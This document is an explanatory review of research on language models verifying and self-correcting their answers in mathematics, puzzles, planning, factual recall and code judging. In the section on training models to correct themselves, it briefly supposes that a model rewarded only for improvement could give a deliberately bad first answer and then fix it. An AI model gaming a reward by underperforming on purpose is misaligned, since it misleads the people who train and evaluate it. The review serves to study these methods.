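The verification method strongly affected the measured gap. On GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5 was right 63.87% of the time. Keeping the answers to which it gave the highest probability of "Correct" lowered accuracy by 5.61 points at one threshold. Asking it to reason and give a verdict raised accuracy by 1.79 points, and a five-round tournament raised it by 3.16. A measured gap therefore depends on both the model and how it is asked to verify answers. The published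 figures may also be slightly overstated, because Song and colleagues reported results for the best-performing thresholds.

Different checks also caught different errors. Qwen-2 72B gained at most 2.51 points from any one of three checks, but 3.65 points when an answer had to pass all three.

Their best-known finding is that the relative gap rises with pretraining compute when the checks are suitable, such as reasoning followed by a score. Results for the Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, with answers kept if they scored at least 8 out of 10, show why the relative gap rises.

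| Qwen-2 model | Accuracy | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.19% | 0.64 points | 1.58% |
| 1.5B | 48.82% | 2.78 points | 9.96% |
| 7B | 76.42% | 1.97 points | 13.73% |
| 72B | 81.69% | 2.08 points | 14.34% |

Between the second and fourth rows, the relative gap grew while the absolute gap shrank. The larger model made fewer errors to begin with, so each error removed was a larger share of the total. As the earlier calculation showed, the relative gap can grow this way without any improvement in judgment. Song and colleagues found no clear trend in the absolute gap.

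An experiment that varied the verifier while keeping the generator fixed gives better evidence that larger models judge better. The gap grew with the verifier's pretraining computation. With the verifier fixed, the gap shrank as the generator became stronger. The paper attributes this to stronger models making errors that are harder to detect, which is plausible, although a very accurate generator also leaves less room for improvement.

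The paper also states that small models cannot improve themselves, with gaps at or below zero for nearly every check. That is true of Qwen-1.5 0.5B, but the gaps reported for two of its other examples, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, are mostly positive, though often tiny, so it would be fairer to say that small models gain very little.

For coding agents, a more serious limitation is that the trend didn't hold consistently in instruction-trained models. It was absent in the chat versions of Qwen-1.5 and the instruction-trained versions of Qwen-2.5. It appeared in the chat versions of Llama-2, but there were only three of them. Agents run on heavily instruction-trained models, so it would be unwise to extend the curve to them.

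### Repeated self-improvement

If filtering improves a model's answers, training on the filtered answers should produce a better model, which could then filter its own answers again. Song and colleagues tried this with four Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models from 7 to 72 billion parameters. On harder mathematics problems, the same drop took four rounds.

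The first round also showed why it helps to measure the gap separately from the training result. The accuracy of the 7B and 14B models rose by more than the gap could explain. They had learned to put their answers in the format the grader required, so some answers that had been right all along now counted as correct. Based on accuracy alone, the extra points would have seemed to come from self-verification.

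Training on filtered answers also made the models' answers less varied. After several rounds, the 7B model was more likely to solve a problem in one or a few attempts but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Song and colleagues suspected that the model was rejecting rare correct answers and converging on wrong ones that it approved. Filtering with the true answers prevented this loss, but filtering with the much larger 72B model, which still made mistakes, did not.

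### Sudoku

Sudoku should be a favourable case for verification. Song and colleagues used 288 puzzles on a 4×4 grid, where each row, column and 2×2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. Checking a completed grid means checking these twelve groups and confirming that the solver hasn't changed the given numbers.

Before filtering, 8.82% of Qwen-2 72B's solutions were correct. Filtering added 16.99 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. For the three smaller Qwen-2 models, the gap was within a tenth of a point of zero. The pattern was similar after instruction training, with a gap of 22.97 points for the 72B model and 0.13 for the 7B model.

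Size alone didn't ensure that filtering would help. Filtering raised Llama-3.1 70B's accuracy by 5.5 points but lowered Llama-3 70B's. Llama-2 70B was right 0.86% of the time before filtering, and its gap was −0.86 points, so essentially none of the solutions it kept were correct.

These results suggest that a check that takes little computation is not necessarily easy for a language model. Most of the models gained something on school mathematics, where the difference between solving and checking seems smaller, but nothing on Sudoku. Song and colleagues suggest that the training data included examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudokus. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the results. The explanation fits Stechly and colleagues' objection that a task's computational complexity may have little to do with how well a language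 model performs it.

Complexity theory is also of little use for puzzles this small. Only 288 completed 4×4 grids follow the rules, so a short program could solve any of these puzzles by trying every grid.

### Trivia and the difference between recall and recognition

Song and colleagues expected no gap on factual questions, reasoning that a model needs the same knowledge to answer a question and to check the answer. They tested this on 3,610 items from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with short answers. The Qwen-2 models' accuracy ranged from 6.51% to 41.45%, and filtering changed it by less than a percentage point. However, they used only the "Correct" or "Incorrect" check, which their mathematics results had shown to be less stable than checks with written reasoning.

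*The Future of Facts* challenges this result with experiments on how models learn facts. The researchers invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences stating them. They then asked each model to supply the missing answer and to judge proposed answers. The models consistently learned to judge before they learned to answer. When training continued on unrelated facts, the ability to answer collapsed, while the ability to judge declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher level.

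After training on sentences that replaced a fact with a new answer, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the new and the old one when judging. By analogy, a model might write the current name of a library function but still approve code that uses the old name, though the experiments didn't include code.

The researchers also tested commercial models on stock market closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. They expected the web to contain much more about stock prices than about lottery numbers. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answer for poorly covered events. They needed less coverage to recognise an answer than to recall it, and with enough coverage they could do both. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time, but accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered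 ones.

More reasoning did not help the models recall these facts. Raising the reasoning effort of the smaller GPT 5.4 Mini from low to medium increased its generation accuracy only from 30% to 31%. The share of correct statements it accepted rose from 71% to 91%, but the share of wrong statements it rejected fell from 54% to 43%. At least for this model, more reasoning mostly increased the tendency to accept statements, whether they were correct or wrong.

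The paper calculates a raw gap by subtracting generation accuracy from verification accuracy, but its results show why this comparison misleads. Nano, the smallest model in the GPT 5.4 family, had the family's largest raw gap, 39 points at low reasoning effort. It got 0% of the answers right, partly because it often refused to answer, and judged only 39% of the statements correctly on a test where guessing would score 50%. The full-sized GPT 5.4 judged 73% correctly but had a smaller raw gap of 28 points. The paper also defines a measure that reveals this problem by subtracting the score for guessing.

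*The Future of Facts* suggests that Song and colleagues found no gap because the models had seen the facts often enough to both recall and recognise them. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the models' scores, since they answered at most 41.45% of the questions correctly. It could still be true if nearly every fact was either very familiar to the model or entirely unknown to it, but neither study tested this.

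A simpler explanation is that the two studies tested different things. *The Future of Facts* gave the models the correct answer to judge, while Song and colleagues had them choose among their own answers. A model that would recognise the right answer but never produces it can do well on the first test and gain nothing on the second, because the right answer isn't there to choose. The wrong answers also differed, and a basketball score that a researcher has altered at random may be easier to reject than one the model guessed because it seemed likely. *The Future of Facts* did not test whether models could improve by selecting among their own answers.

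The same limitation applies to code. If a model only ever writes `list(set(xs))` to remove duplicates, it can't reach `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` by filtering its own attempts, even if it would recognise that as the right way. Its judgment helps only when the better program comes from elsewhere, such as the documentation or another model.

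## Self-critique without outside evidence in reasoning and planning

In 2023 several research groups reported that a language model could improve its answers by criticising them. In Self-Refine, one of the best-known methods, a model writes an answer, comments on it and rewrites it, and can repeat the cycle. Madaan and colleagues, who introduced the method, claimed that a model whose first answer falls short "can often provide useful feedback and improve its own output accordingly" (quoted in Stechly et al.).

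Tyen and colleagues report that self-critique can work well for style and quality, but that Madaan and colleagues' own results on mathematics already showed its weakness on reasoning. This makes sense because a critic can ask for a clearer sentence without knowing any right answer, but has to notice that a sum is wrong before correcting it.

### Who decides when to stop

Some early successes of self-critique on reasoning tasks relied on access to the correct answers. Huang and colleagues found that two methods from 2023, Reflexion and RCI, compared each answer with the correct one and stopped revising as soon as they matched. The model therefore never had a chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one, and any revision that happened to be correct was kept.

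Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again in light of the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, the researchers used the correct label to decide when to stop. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. They used questions from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA, which is multiple choice, and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. The models had to recall those facts from memory.

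| Model and benchmark | First answer | Correct label decides | Model decides, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

In every row, accuracy rose with the label and fell without it. But the gains with the label don't necessarily involve real correction. Stechly and colleagues point out that a very simple program can solve a multiple-choice question if it is told after each guess whether it was right. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two more random guesses among the remaining four would fix half of GPT-3.5's wrong answers. That would raise its accuracy to 87.9%, almost the 89.7% it reached by reviewing its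 work.

GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA probably has a similar cause. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards choosing a different option. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer 74.7% of the time, but when it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

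The harm was much smaller for GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model tested. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 91.5% to between 90% and 91%, depending on which of three review requests it received. The test had only 200 questions, so this is a drop of one to three questions. The results show that self-critique didn't help this model, but they are weak evidence that it hurt.

Huang and colleagues also objected to comparisons that give self-critique more model calls than the alternative. They tested a debate in which three copies of ChatGPT criticised each other's answers to GSM8K problems. The debate used nine responses in total and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

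The other problem was that the review prompt sometimes told the model more about the task than the first request had. On CommonGen-Hard, where a model has to write text that includes a given set of words, Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-critique raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues wrote a more informative first request, the first answer scored 81.8, and self-critique lowered this to 75.1. A coding agent could likewise seem to improve through self-critique if it received a vague task followed by a precise checklist for reviewing its work.

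### GPT-4 on puzzles and plans

Stechly and colleagues thought that benchmarks like GSM8K were too easy to show much and that models might have memorised parts of them, so they chose tasks for which they could generate new problems and check every answer with a program. Besides graph colouring and Blocksworld, they used the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, one of GPT-4's answers was 6/(1/4), which equals 24 but leaves out one of the 1s. Their fourth task was Mystery Blocksworld, a version of Blocksworld with the names of the actions and objects disguised.

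In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 proposed a solution and was then asked separately to check it. If it approved the solution, the loop stopped. Otherwise it tried again, with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a sound verifier checked the solution, and its feedback either said only that the answer was wrong or also identified the first error. A final condition gave no feedback and repeated the original request until the sound verifier accepted an answer. The table gives accuracy on 100 problems per task.

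| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier, "wrong" only | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier, first error named | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| 15 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 fresh attempts, sound verifier | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
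| Majority vote among 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, although two of those drops amount to only a few problems each. A sound verifier raised accuracy on all four. Most of that gain remained when GPT-4 tried again without feedback, so it came largely from having many attempts and a reliable way to pick a correct one. Taking a majority vote over the same number of attempts, without a verifier, improved accuracy by almost nothing.

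Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback made very little difference. This holds for three tasks, but in Blocksworld GPT-4's accuracy was 60% when it was told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when it was also told the first error. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) had also found, in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, that error reports from VAL, a program that checks plans, helped GPT-4 produce better plans.

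### A verifier that rejected nearly everything

GPT-4's weakness as a verifier helps explain why self-critique did so badly on graph colouring. Stechly and colleagues tested the model separately as a verifier on 500 colourings, and 72.4% of its verdicts were right. Rejecting every colouring would have scored 76.4%.

GPT-4 accepted only 30 of the 500 colourings: 5 of the 118 correct ones and 25 of the 382 wrong ones. Its precision was therefore 16.7%, while 23.6% of the whole set was correct. The verifier gain was −6.9 points, so a colouring picked at random was more likely to be correct than one GPT-4 had accepted.

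The 23.6% needs some care in interpretation because GPT-4 produced only 100 of the 500 colourings, 18 of them correct. The researchers constructed the other 400: 100 correct, 100 with a single error, 100 that used too many colours, and 100 random.

GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of correct colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones. At those rates, the colourings it accepts are correct less often than the full set, whatever the mix of correct and wrong colourings. If 18% were correct, as among GPT-4's own colourings, the precision would be about 12%. But the difference between the two rates is based on few acceptances and could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that GPT-4's approval was unrelated to correctness than that it was a sign of error.

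GPT-4 typically erred in these verdicts by claiming that a line joined two points of the same colour when none did. It made this error on 72 of the 100 colourings that the researchers had constructed to be correct.

GPT-4's later attempts must also have been worse than its first, because false rejections alone can't explain why accuracy fell from 16% to 2%. If it had rejected every correct colouring but each new attempt had been as good as the first, its last attempt would still have been right about 16% of the time. A decline is plausible because each later attempt followed a growing list of complaints about lines that didn't exist.

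In the Game of 24, GPT-4 correctly judged 95.5% of random expressions that researchers had generated but only 71% of expressions it had written itself. A test on artificial errors can therefore overstate how well a model will check its own answers.

### Where self-critique worked

Blocksworld was the exception, and GPT-4's verdicts on a sample of 100 of its own plans help explain why. It accepted 53 of the 55 correct plans and rejected 28 of the 45 wrong ones. Of the 70 plans it accepted, 75.7% were correct, compared with 55% of the whole sample. GPT-4 rarely rejected correct plans, so asking it to try again could do little harm.

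These numbers come from a small sample, and the summary figures for the Blocksworld verifier are inconsistent. Stechly and colleagues report 71.8% accuracy over 500 plans, but their error counts imply 82.4%.

GPT-4 was much worse at explaining what was wrong with a plan than at judging whether the plan would work. Forty of its own plans contained an action that couldn't be carried out. It rejected 25 of them but never correctly named the first such action and the condition it broke. The improvement in Blocksworld therefore probably came from rejecting bad plans and trying again rather than from identifying what was wrong.

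In one task, the Game of 24, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict cut its false rejection rate from 20.7% to 4.3% and its false acceptance rate from 10.4% to 0.2%. Accuracy with self-critique rose from 3% to 32%, not far below the 38% that GPT-4 reached with a sound verifier that reported the error. The checks took 17 times as much output.

The same request did not help with graph colouring, where accuracy in the full loop was 0%. GPT-4 now accepted 47 of the 118 correct colourings and 41 of the 382 wrong ones, so its approval was now some evidence that a colouring was correct. But it still rejected 60% of the correct colourings, and each rejection led to another revision. In Blocksworld, step-by-step checking made almost no difference, with accuracy at 53% with it and 55% without it.

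One likely reason for the contrast is that the checks differ in length. Checking an answer in the Game of 24 takes a few sums, whereas checking a colouring means looking up every edge in the graph, and a single mistake can make the verdict wrong.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Better checking won't help a model much unless it can fix errors once it knows where they are. PaLM 2 fixed some of its wrong answers when Tyen and colleagues told it where the first error was, and they concluded that the main bottleneck was finding errors, not fixing them.

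The repairs also made some correct answers wrong. PaLM 2 redid its work from any faulty step, even if the original answer was right, and on one puzzle this turned 11.43% of the correct answers into wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues calculated that on the puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, a model that was right 50% of the time would improve to 68.6%, but one that was right 99% of the time would fall to 92.8%. These figures are rough, since the study had only 45 correct answers to that puzzle, but as with any revision, the net effect depends on how many answers were right to begin with.

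Tyen and colleagues simulated error finders of varying accuracy and found that, for most puzzles, the gains began to exceed the losses when the finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. Even GPT-4 was less accurate than that overall.

More thorough checking didn't reliably close this gap. When the models judged each step separately instead of the whole solution at once, they more often reported errors in flawless solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each judgment risks a false alarm, so a solution with many steps gives the model many chances to raise one. Judging each step with written reasoning raised GPT-4's accuracy on shuffled objects from 65.33% to 90.67%, but lowered it on logical deduction from 67.67% to 10.33%.

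They also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find errors, each time using four of the puzzles and testing it on the fifth. It beat the larger version, which lacked this training, on four of the five puzzles, though its best score was only 37.67%. Training helped the model find errors on unfamiliar puzzles, but not nearly enough for useful repairs.

### Retests on newer models

GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama-2 date from 2023, so their failures are weak evidence of what current models can do. Later retests have found both large gains and further losses.

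The clearest reversal is in planning. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had models from 2024 plan, criticise and replan until they approved their own plans or ran out of rounds. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 49.8% to 89.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also improved from 18.9% to 32.8% on a hard set of delivery-planning problems. Gemma-2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld, and Bohnet and colleagues suggest that larger and more capable models are better at improving their own work.

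The critique prompt spelled out much of the checking procedure. It listed each action's conditions and effects, with instructions to go through the plan in order, checking the conditions and working out the new arrangement of blocks after every action. In theory, these steps make a plan easy to check. With the addition of a majority vote among five critiques, Gemini 1.5 Pro came close on Blocksworld to the accuracy it reached with a sound verifier.

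It is hard to tell how much of the improvement over the 2023 results came from the instructions and how much from the models. GPT-4 had gained nothing from step-by-step checking in Blocksworld, which suggests that the models made the difference, but its instructions were less detailed. The comparison is also between one plan and up to ten rounds of revision, although much of the improvement came in the first round. Planning problems also state every permitted action and its effects, which requests to coding agents almost never do.

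None of those models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) tested 29 open models, including several reasoning models, on GSM8K, yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ), and questions about cause and effect (Corr2Cause). Each model answered, then revised its answer once. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

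Zhang counted the answers that each revision repaired and broke. The last three models in the table are reasoning models.

| Model and test | Repaired | Broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 122 | 159 | −1.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 381 | 44 | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 130 | 44 | +6.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 301 | 50 | +11.2 points |
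| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 213 | 49 | +7.3 points |

Some of these gains may be less impressive than they look, because a poor first attempt is easy to improve, as CommonGen-Hard showed. Llama-3.1-8B began at only 17.4% on GSM8K, while Song and colleagues measured 76.42% for Qwen-2 7B, an older model of similar size without instruction training.

Self-critique is also harder to assess in reasoning models, because a second pass can simply give them more time to think. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers on GSM8K and broke 31, but about half of its first attempts hit a length limit before the model had finished reasoning. Zhang therefore warns against treating the result as a comparison of two complete attempts. The length limits and other settings also differed between models, so the table can't be used to rank them.

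The wording of the revision request still affected accuracy. On BoolQ, Zhang gave 11 models five instructions for revising the same first answers, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request lowered it least, while more forceful requests to switch answers led models to change more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones.

Other recent work is also divided. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports that self-critique without outside evidence brought substantial gains, especially on complex tasks, although methods that consulted outside sources gave more consistent results. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that when small models tried to correct themselves, accuracy eventually fell as their reasoning got longer. The same was true of reasoning models.

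The title of Huang and colleagues' paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, is too sweeping for today's models, though the word "yet" left room for models to improve. The paper's main warning still applies, because asking a model to reconsider can make its answers worse, and the average change in accuracy doesn't show how many correct answers became wrong.

### Training models to correct themselves

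Developers can also train a model to revise well instead of relying on how a request is worded. Zhang cites SCoRe, by Kumar and colleagues, and S²R, by Ma and colleagues, which use reinforcement learning to teach models to verify and correct their answers. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and rewards make it more likely to repeat the kinds that succeed.

If the reward depends on known correct answers, the method still uses outside evidence, but only during training. This avoids Huang and colleagues' objection that anyone who already has the correct answer doesn't need a model, because the trained model can apply what it learned to questions whose answers nobody has supplied.

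Rewarding correction itself is tricky, though. A model rewarded for correct final answers can succeed by getting its first answer right and never changing it. That would be good for the user, but it wouldn't teach the model to notice its mistakes. If only improvement were rewarded, the model could start with a deliberately bad answer and then fix it.

### Checking another model's answers

A different model might find mistakes that a model can't find in its own answers. Lu and colleagues compared models judging their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. Their main comparison covered 21 models with instruction or reasoning training, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The nine problem sets ranged from Sudoku and competition mathematics to general knowledge, but none involved code.

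Verifier gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and largest when they judged answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate judges overall, but they didn't gain more from judging themselves. Compared with weaker solvers, they accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families.

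Lu and colleagues suspected that models favour solutions that resemble their own, so they measured how similar different models' written solutions were. The more the solver's solutions resembled the verifier's, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. This could happen if similar models share misconceptions. For example, a model that treats sets as ordered would both write `list(set(xs))` and approve it.

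Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' problem-solving accuracy by 35.4% on average. It also widened the difference between how well they judged other model families' answers and how well they judged their own. They became better judges of other families' answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers, and their verifier gain when judging themselves fell.

Part of the apparent advantage of judging other families comes from differences in solver strength, not from similarity. A strong model judging itself sees only a strong solver's answers, while the answers it judges from other families include those of much weaker models. Weaker solvers leave more room for improvement, and their mistakes are probably easier to spot.

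Someone who runs a coding agent usually has a fixed solver and wants to know which model should check its work. The averages for strong verifiers don't show which model is best for that solver. Lu and colleagues' results give a reason to try a model from another family, but a much weaker model could easily miss mistakes that a stronger one would catch. A more useful comparison would have several models judge the same answers from the same solver.

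### Models that have already checked

Another possible reason the stronger models gain so little from judging their own answers, according to Lu and colleagues, is that these models have already done some checking by the time they answer. A reasoning model often stops in the middle of a solution to question a step or try another approach.

To see how common this was, Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". They found at least one in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, which are Qwen models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. For Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, the figure was 1% to 2%.

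These counts are crude, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything or check a result without using any of the phrases. Still, the difference between the families is so large that it probably reflects a real change in how the models work. It doesn't prove that the earlier checking makes the later checking unhelpful, since the same models also make fewer mistakes to begin with.

The explanation is plausible because the second check would probably miss the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in its drafts and catches 60 of them while drafting. If a second check caught 60% of the remaining 40, it would find another 24. But if the model misread the question, it will probably misread it again, and a second check that repeats the first will find none. A verifier that misses different mistakes, or evidence from outside the model, can still find some of the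 40.

Zhang's results seem to conflict with this, because DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which Lu and colleagues also tested, gained 6.5 points on GSM8K from a second pass. But Lu and colleagues asked for a verdict on a finished answer, while Zhang asked for a new answer, which gives the model another chance to solve the problem. Lu and colleagues also allowed much longer solutions than Zhang allowed Phi-4-reasoning-plus. If Zhang's limits for the DeepSeek model were similarly tight, its second pass may have completed checks that a longer first pass would have included.

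The finding also appears to contradict Song and colleagues, who found that the relative gap grew with pretraining compute. Lu and colleagues reply that that study used older models, and that in their own data the older families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, also gained more from self-verification than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. On this view, Song and colleagues measured how much checking helps models that seldom check their work unprompted.

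The two results can both be true for a simpler reason. Song and colleagues found their trend only in the relative gap, whereas verifier gain is an absolute measure. A stronger model, which starts with fewer errors, can remove a larger share of them and still gain fewer points.

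## Judging code by reading it

The self-critique experiments mostly used puzzles, plans and mathematics. Code might be easier for a model to judge, because every step of a program is written out and training data contains a lot of code. But can a model judge programs better than it writes them if it can't run them?

Benchmarks of code judging require a model to pick the better of two programs, decide whether a single program is correct, or estimate how likely it is to be correct. A model can do well on one of these tasks and badly on the others.

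### Why picking the better program is not enough

Suppose a model scores programs from 0 to 100. On an easy problem it gives the correct program 90 and the wrong one 70, and on a hard problem it gives them 40 and 20. It picks the correct program from each pair. But an agent with only one program needs a cut-off for accepting it, and no cut-off classifies all four programs correctly. A cut-off of 50, for example, accepts the wrong program for the easy problem and rejects the correct one for the hard problem. The agent also may not have a correct program, whereas a pair in a benchmark always contains one.

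Conversely, a model that recognises which problems it usually fails can give many correct verdicts even if it can't distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same problem.

A model's probability estimates also have to be calibrated, meaning that they match how often the programs work. For example, about 70% of the programs it gives a 70% chance of working should work.

### Choosing between two programs

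*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these tests of paired choice. It starts with 1,055 competition problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that keeps adding newly published problems so that models are less likely to have trained on them. Strong models wrote several programs for each problem, and the researchers paired programs that passed every test with programs that failed at least one. They dropped problems where all attempts passed or all failed, which left 2,103 pairs. The judges could not run any code, but most wrote their own solution first and compared the two programs with it.

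Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct program 82.0% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 79.2%; guessing would score 50%. Models without reasoning training did little better than guessing, with 58.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, reached 71.2% and easily beat two 70-billion-parameter models trained specifically for judging. Current models probably score higher than these.

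Swapping the order of the two programs changed some judges' accuracy by up to 14 points, although Gemini 2.5 Pro's changed very little. Jiang and colleagues therefore showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Judges' accuracy also depended on which model wrote the programs. Twelve judges averaged 79.5% on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 62.1% on programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.5% on Claude's programs and 72.9% on its own, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored lower on Gemini's programs (61.3%) than on its own (73.4%). Gemini's mistakes therefore seem to have been harder for judges in general to spot, not just for Gemini itself, as one would expect if stronger programmers make subtler mistakes.

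Jiang and colleagues also had ten open models score each program separately, from 1 to 5. Between 37% and 60% of the pairs ended in a tie, and a judge that gave both programs a 5 had approved a faulty one. Qwen3-14B scored the correct program higher in 45.5% of pairs and the wrong one higher in 7.6%, and tied the rest. If ties were settled by a coin flip, the model would be right 68.9% of the time, close to the 72.4% it reached by comparing the programs directly. Qwen3-32B dropped further, from 74.9% with direct comparison to 64.1% with separate scores.

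### Accepting or rejecting one program

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, asked eight models whether each of 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions was correct. People wrote some of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted 72% of the correct Java functions but also 50% of the wrong ones. In Python, it accepted 46% of the correct functions and 35% of the wrong ones. If half the functions in each language were correct, 59% of the Java functions it accepted would be correct, and 57% of the Python ones.

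These figures are dated, since GPT-4-turbo is from 2023 and was not a reasoning model, but the study's analysis of why judges go wrong is still useful. In a sample of false acceptances by all eight models, 37% came from missing a bug in the function, 32% from not knowing about the surrounding code, and 27% from ambiguous requirements. Better reading would mainly have helped with the missed bugs. Among false rejections, the most common cause, at 33%, was that the judge flagged statements that weren't in the function or reported features as missing when they were there.

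When GPT-4-turbo judged Java functions, the share it approved exceeded the share that passed the tests by 41 percentage points for its own functions and by 19 to 35 points for functions by other models. Crupi and colleagues rate this self-bias as minimal.

The judging model rejected correct code much more often when a person had written it. All the human-written functions had passed the tests, yet it rejected 47% of those in Java. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. The human-written functions may also have solved harder problems on average, because they covered every problem, while the models' correct functions covered only problems that a model could solve.

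To test whether the models understood the code they had judged correctly, Crupi and colleagues took 332 correct functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had accepted. They used a tool to plant a bug in each function, and also rewrote each one without changing what it did, for instance by renaming a variable or changing the type of loop. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python, so some of its success with the planted bugs may have come from a tendency to reject altered code. Planted bugs are also probably easier to spot than bugs in code that models write, and GPT-4-turbo had missed half of those in Java.

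More recent work suggests that models are too quick to reject code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a correct and a buggy program for each of more than 700 tasks. The models often rejected the correct programs, and did so more often when the prompt also asked them to explain the fault and fix it, probably because asking for a fix implies that something needs fixing.

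Longer prompts sometimes help. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), GPT-4o's score on one set of short Python tasks rose from 52.4% to 85.4% when the prompt told it to compare behaviours instead of asking directly for a verdict. On another set, a prompt that asked for reflection lowered its score from 63.7% to 48.3%.

### When the same model writes and judges

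The judges in these results mostly read programs they had not written, so the results don't show whether a model judges code better than it writes it. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) make this comparison in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote ten programs per problem and then judged each of their own programs with a single word, yes or no. The problems came from LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, which contains more practical tasks that call software libraries.

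The paper reports the share of programs that pass the tests (p), the share that the model approves (y), and the model's balanced accuracy (b), which averages its acceptance rate on correct programs and its rejection rate on wrong ones. The verifier gain follows from these:

verifier gain = p(1 − p)(2b − 1) / y

The table shows the gains and the acceptance rates calculated in this way.

| Model and benchmark | Programs that pass | Correct ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Approved programs that pass | Verifier gain |
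|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 55% | 80% | 31% | 76% | +21 points |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 40% | 82% | 65% | 46% | +6 points |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 80% | 50% | 24% | 89% | +9 points |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 46% | 55% | 32% | 59% | +14 points |

By this measure, both models judged code better than they wrote it on both benchmarks. However, gpt-oss rejected half of its correct programs on LiveCodeBench. Because most of its programs were correct, about 73% of those it rejected were fine, so an agent that rewrote everything it rejected would mostly be rewriting working code.

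Qwen3-Coder had the opposite problem on BigCodeBench. It approved 65% of its wrong programs, and more than half of the programs it approved were faulty. BigCodeBench tasks are closer to everyday programming than competition problems are, but each involves writing a single function rather than changing a large project.

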